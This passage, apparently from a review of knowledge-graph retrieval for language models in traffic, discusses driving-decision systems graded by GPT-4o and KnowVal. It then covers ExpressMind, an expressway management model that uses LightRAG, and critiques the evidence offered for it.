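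The step from theory to driving decisions is the most interesting part, because knowing a rule doesn't guarantee applying it. However, GPT-4o graded the decisions and no vehicle carried them out, so a better score means closer agreement with a judge's idea of safe behaviour, as in the Florida study. *KnowVal*, another automated driving system, also retrieves from a graph of traffic laws and adds principles of defensive driving and ethical norms.

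#### ExpressMind

*ExpressMind* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model for running Chinese expressways. The model retrieves from a graph that LightRAG extracts from expressway texts. The system searches the graph for specific terms, such as "long queue", and for broader topics, such as "traffic congestion". When a new document arrives, LightRAG extracts a small graph from it and merges that into the existing one, so the operator doesn't need to rebuild the whole graph.

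On 300 questions about regulations and technical specifications, the knowledge base raised the probability of professional terms appearing in an answer by 16.7%. This is weak evidence of correctness, because an answer can use the right term and still give the wrong speed limit. The developers also do not report a test of plain text retrieval over the same documents.

General models already know much of this field. Qwen-32B scored 97.9% on multiple-choice questions about expressway law without any special training, and ExpressMind scored 98.4%. Retrieval is more likely to be useful for current road conditions and new incident reports, which the knowledge base also holds. The developers have deployed ExpressMind in Shandong's expressway management system, where it answers staff questions and drafts responses to incidents.
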